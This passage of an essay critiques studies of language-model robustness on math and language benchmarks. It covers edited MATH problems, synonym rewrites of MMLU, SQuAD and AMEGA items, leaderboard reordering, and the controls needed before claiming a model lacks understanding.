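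In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that those three sat next to one another. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in adjacent seats, so the answer is 1/12. Changing ten people to twelve would be a simple edit, since the same method gives 12/220. In the hard edit, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solution accounted for all three sitting together but not for the order, and gave 1/12.

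The two kinds of edit should separate three kinds of learning.

| What the model has learned | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer by heart | right | wrong | wrong |
| A method for problems that look like this | right | right | wrong, by the old method |
| How to choose a method from the problem's content | right | right | right, unless the problem is too hard |

The original problems came from the training and test portions of MATH, a public benchmark. MetaMath-13B, an older model, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% after a simple edit. On the test problems, it scored 5.2% before the edit and 7.8% after. This is strong evidence that the model had memorised particular training problems, because difficulty alone would not cause a large drop on the training problems and none on the test problems.

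The stronger models had a different pattern. O1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. Stable results after simple edits are evidence against the model having memorised the answers, but the fall after hard edits does not by itself show that it used memorised methods. The annotators deliberately made the hard versions require harder skills, so a model that had never seen the originals would probably do worse on them too.

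Comparing results on the training and test problems partly checks whether models memorised methods. If a model had tied a method to a problem it saw in training, hard edits should lower its score more on the training problems. O1-mini's score fell by 14.6 points on the training problems and 17.4 on the test problems, while GPT-4o's fell by 31.1 and 22.6. The pattern isn't consistent across models, but this comparison can't rule out memorised methods, because test problems can also leak into training data and a model can learn a standard method from many similar problems.

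Huang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by examining 20 errors on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If they read 20 errors per model, the first estimate is based on eight cases and has a 95% interval of about 22% to 61%. The researchers also knew what kind of mistake they were looking for, and it is not always obvious whether a model has reused an old method or misread the question.

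A less subjective measure is how often the model's answer to the hard version matched the correct answer to the original. For 15 of the 18 models, this happened in less than 10% of errors. The exceptions were o1-mini and two Gemini models, all among the strongest. This fits the researchers' view that memorisation becomes a more prominent cause of errors as other kinds disappear. The measure misses cases in which a model applies the original problem's method to the new numbers and gets a different wrong answer.

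When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the seating problem 20 times, it solved it in half of the attempts, and only 30% of its mistakes reduced the new condition to the old one. Since the model could often find the right method, it had not simply memorised the wrong one.

Huang and colleagues also gave models the original problem and its solution as a worked example. This helped nearly all of them on simple edits. On hard edits, it corrected many answers but made many others wrong, so most models gained less than 5%. The researchers attribute the new errors to models being misled by the example. That is plausible, but some right answers would have become wrong, and some wrong answers right, if the models had tried again without the example. Counting the changes between two runs without an example, and between runs with an unrelated example, would show how many of the errors the original solution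 caused.

The main missing control is a set of unfamiliar problems that are as hard as the hard edits and need the same new methods. If models did worse on the hard edits, which resemble famous problems, than on this set, greater difficulty could not explain the gap. The current design also works only when models' scores have room to fall and a test maker can still write harder versions. Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard, which uses problems from the same benchmark, had a top score of 96.4% in January 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

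### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, SQuAD has questions to be answered from a passage, and AMEGA has medical cases that call for free-form advice. A version of Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each item with synonyms. Separately, a grammar program found sentences that could be restructured, for example into the passive, and the same model rewrote them.

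| Benchmark and measure | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in % | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the reference answer (F1) in % | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence. This conclusion depends on Llama's edits preserving the task. They instructed Llama to preserve meaning and keep technical terms, but they report no check by human readers.

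One of their own examples shows the risk. A question about Abraham Maslow asks which approach expresses his idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, and a name reworded with synonyms usually no longer names the same theory. A psychology student might still guess correctly, but the question now also tests whether the student can recognise a disguised term.

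If such changes made one in six MMLU questions answerable only by guessing among four options, a model with A% accuracy would lose about (A − 25)/6 points. The next table compares the losses under this invented assumption with the measured drops for six models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Measured drop | Drop if one question in six became a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
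| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-3-1b | 38.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The match is imperfect and is not evidence that one question in six was broken, but damaged questions could produce much of the observed pattern. They could also explain why larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 with size), since a small model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. Having people answer a few hundred of the edited questions would distinguish this explanation from brittleness.

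The comparison between synonym edits and structural edits is also uneven. In the printed example, the synonym edit changes the question and all four options, while the structural edit changes only the question. The gap between the two kinds of edit is large on MMLU but small on SQuAD, where the synonym edit had to leave the answer in the passage untouched. Changes to the wording of the answers may therefore explain much of the gap.

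The size of the SQuAD drop depends on the scorer. With synonyms, Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.1 points when scored by exact match with the reference answer, 3.5 by word overlap, and 1.9 by similarity of meaning. Some of the apparent errors were probably acceptable answers in slightly different words. A language model graded the AMEGA answers.

Kostić and colleagues also conclude that these edits make leaderboards unstable. They compared rankings before and after each edit with Kendall's τ:

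τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The 23 models form 253 pairs. On MMLU, τ was 0.98 with synonyms, so only two or three pairs changed order. The lowest τ was 0.87, for structural edits on SQuAD and AMEGA, which means about 16 pairs changed order. Many of the models had nearly equal scores before the edits. On AMEGA, Gemma-3-27b scored 35.4 and Gemma-3-12b scored 35.1, and a gap that small might reverse if the same models answered the same questions again. The study doesn't report how much the rankings change between repeated runs of the unedited benchmarks, so a reader can't tell how many of the roughly 16 reversals the edits caused. Whatever the cause, someone choosing between two models with nearly equal scores should still be wary of the ranking.

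### From a score to a claim about understanding

Such results can turn into general claims. For example, in reviewing earlier work, *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) says many studies have shown that language models lack true mathematical understanding and solve problems only by complex pattern matching.

Before concluding from a fall in accuracy that a model lacks understanding, researchers must rule out a changed task, scorer error, chance and general sensitivity to wording. They must also show that the model failed because it relied on a surface feature, and not because the new problem was harder. The conclusion also requires that relying on that feature be incompatible with understanding, which depends on what "understanding" means.

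Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process in which an agent uses logical steps to reach a novel goal, but a score measures only how often the process ended in the right answer. A student who knows how to solve equations but drops a minus sign in one problem out of ten still has a method, though a fallible one. Likewise, if a model solves 79% of new problems, its failures on the rest do not show how it solved the 79%.

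The content of wrong answers can be more informative than their number if the competing explanations predict different answers. In the kiwi problem they don't, because a model that subtracts any spare number and a model that interprets the question as excluding the small fruit would both answer 185. Liam's shopping is a better case, because a careful reader has no good reason to calculate his bill at last year's prices. Many problems of that kind, with human answers for comparison, would support the claim that a model turns irrelevant numbers into operations. That claim is narrower than "the model cannot reason", but people can test it and developers can act on it.

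Stable averages can mislead in the opposite direction. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original GSM8K questions and 94.9% on the new versions. This is good evidence that it had not just memorised the original answers, but every version of a template needs the same steps, so a model using a fixed method for each familiar type of problem would score just as consistently. O1-mini's accuracy didn't fall at all after simple edits to the competition problems, but it fell by 16 points when the method had to change. Zhang and colleagues found that adding meaningless text to prompts could leave the average unchanged while some answers got better and others got worse. The rerun of the NoOp test was published with a similar caution, that doing well on grade-school problems does not establish that models can "truly reason".

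| Common claim | Evidence it needs | Control most often missing |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is brittle under this edit" | People give both versions the same answer, and the model's answers change more than under repetition or harmless rewording | People's answers to the edited questions |
| "The model memorised the benchmark" | It does better on published problems than on equally hard new ones | A match in difficulty, including the size of the numbers |
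| "The model applies memorised methods" | It makes the errors that the old method predicts, and makes them more often on familiar-looking problems | Unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty |
| "Irrelevant details distract the model" | Careful readers ignore the details and the model does not | A human baseline on the same questions |
| "The edit reshuffles the leaderboard" | More pairs of models change order than in repeated runs | A second run of the unedited benchmark |
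| "The model does not understand" | A stated definition, and errors across several tasks that fit it better than they fit other explanations | A comparison with people who do understand |
| "The model understands, because its score is stable" | It also changes its answer or method when it should, question by question | Edits that change the correct answer or method |
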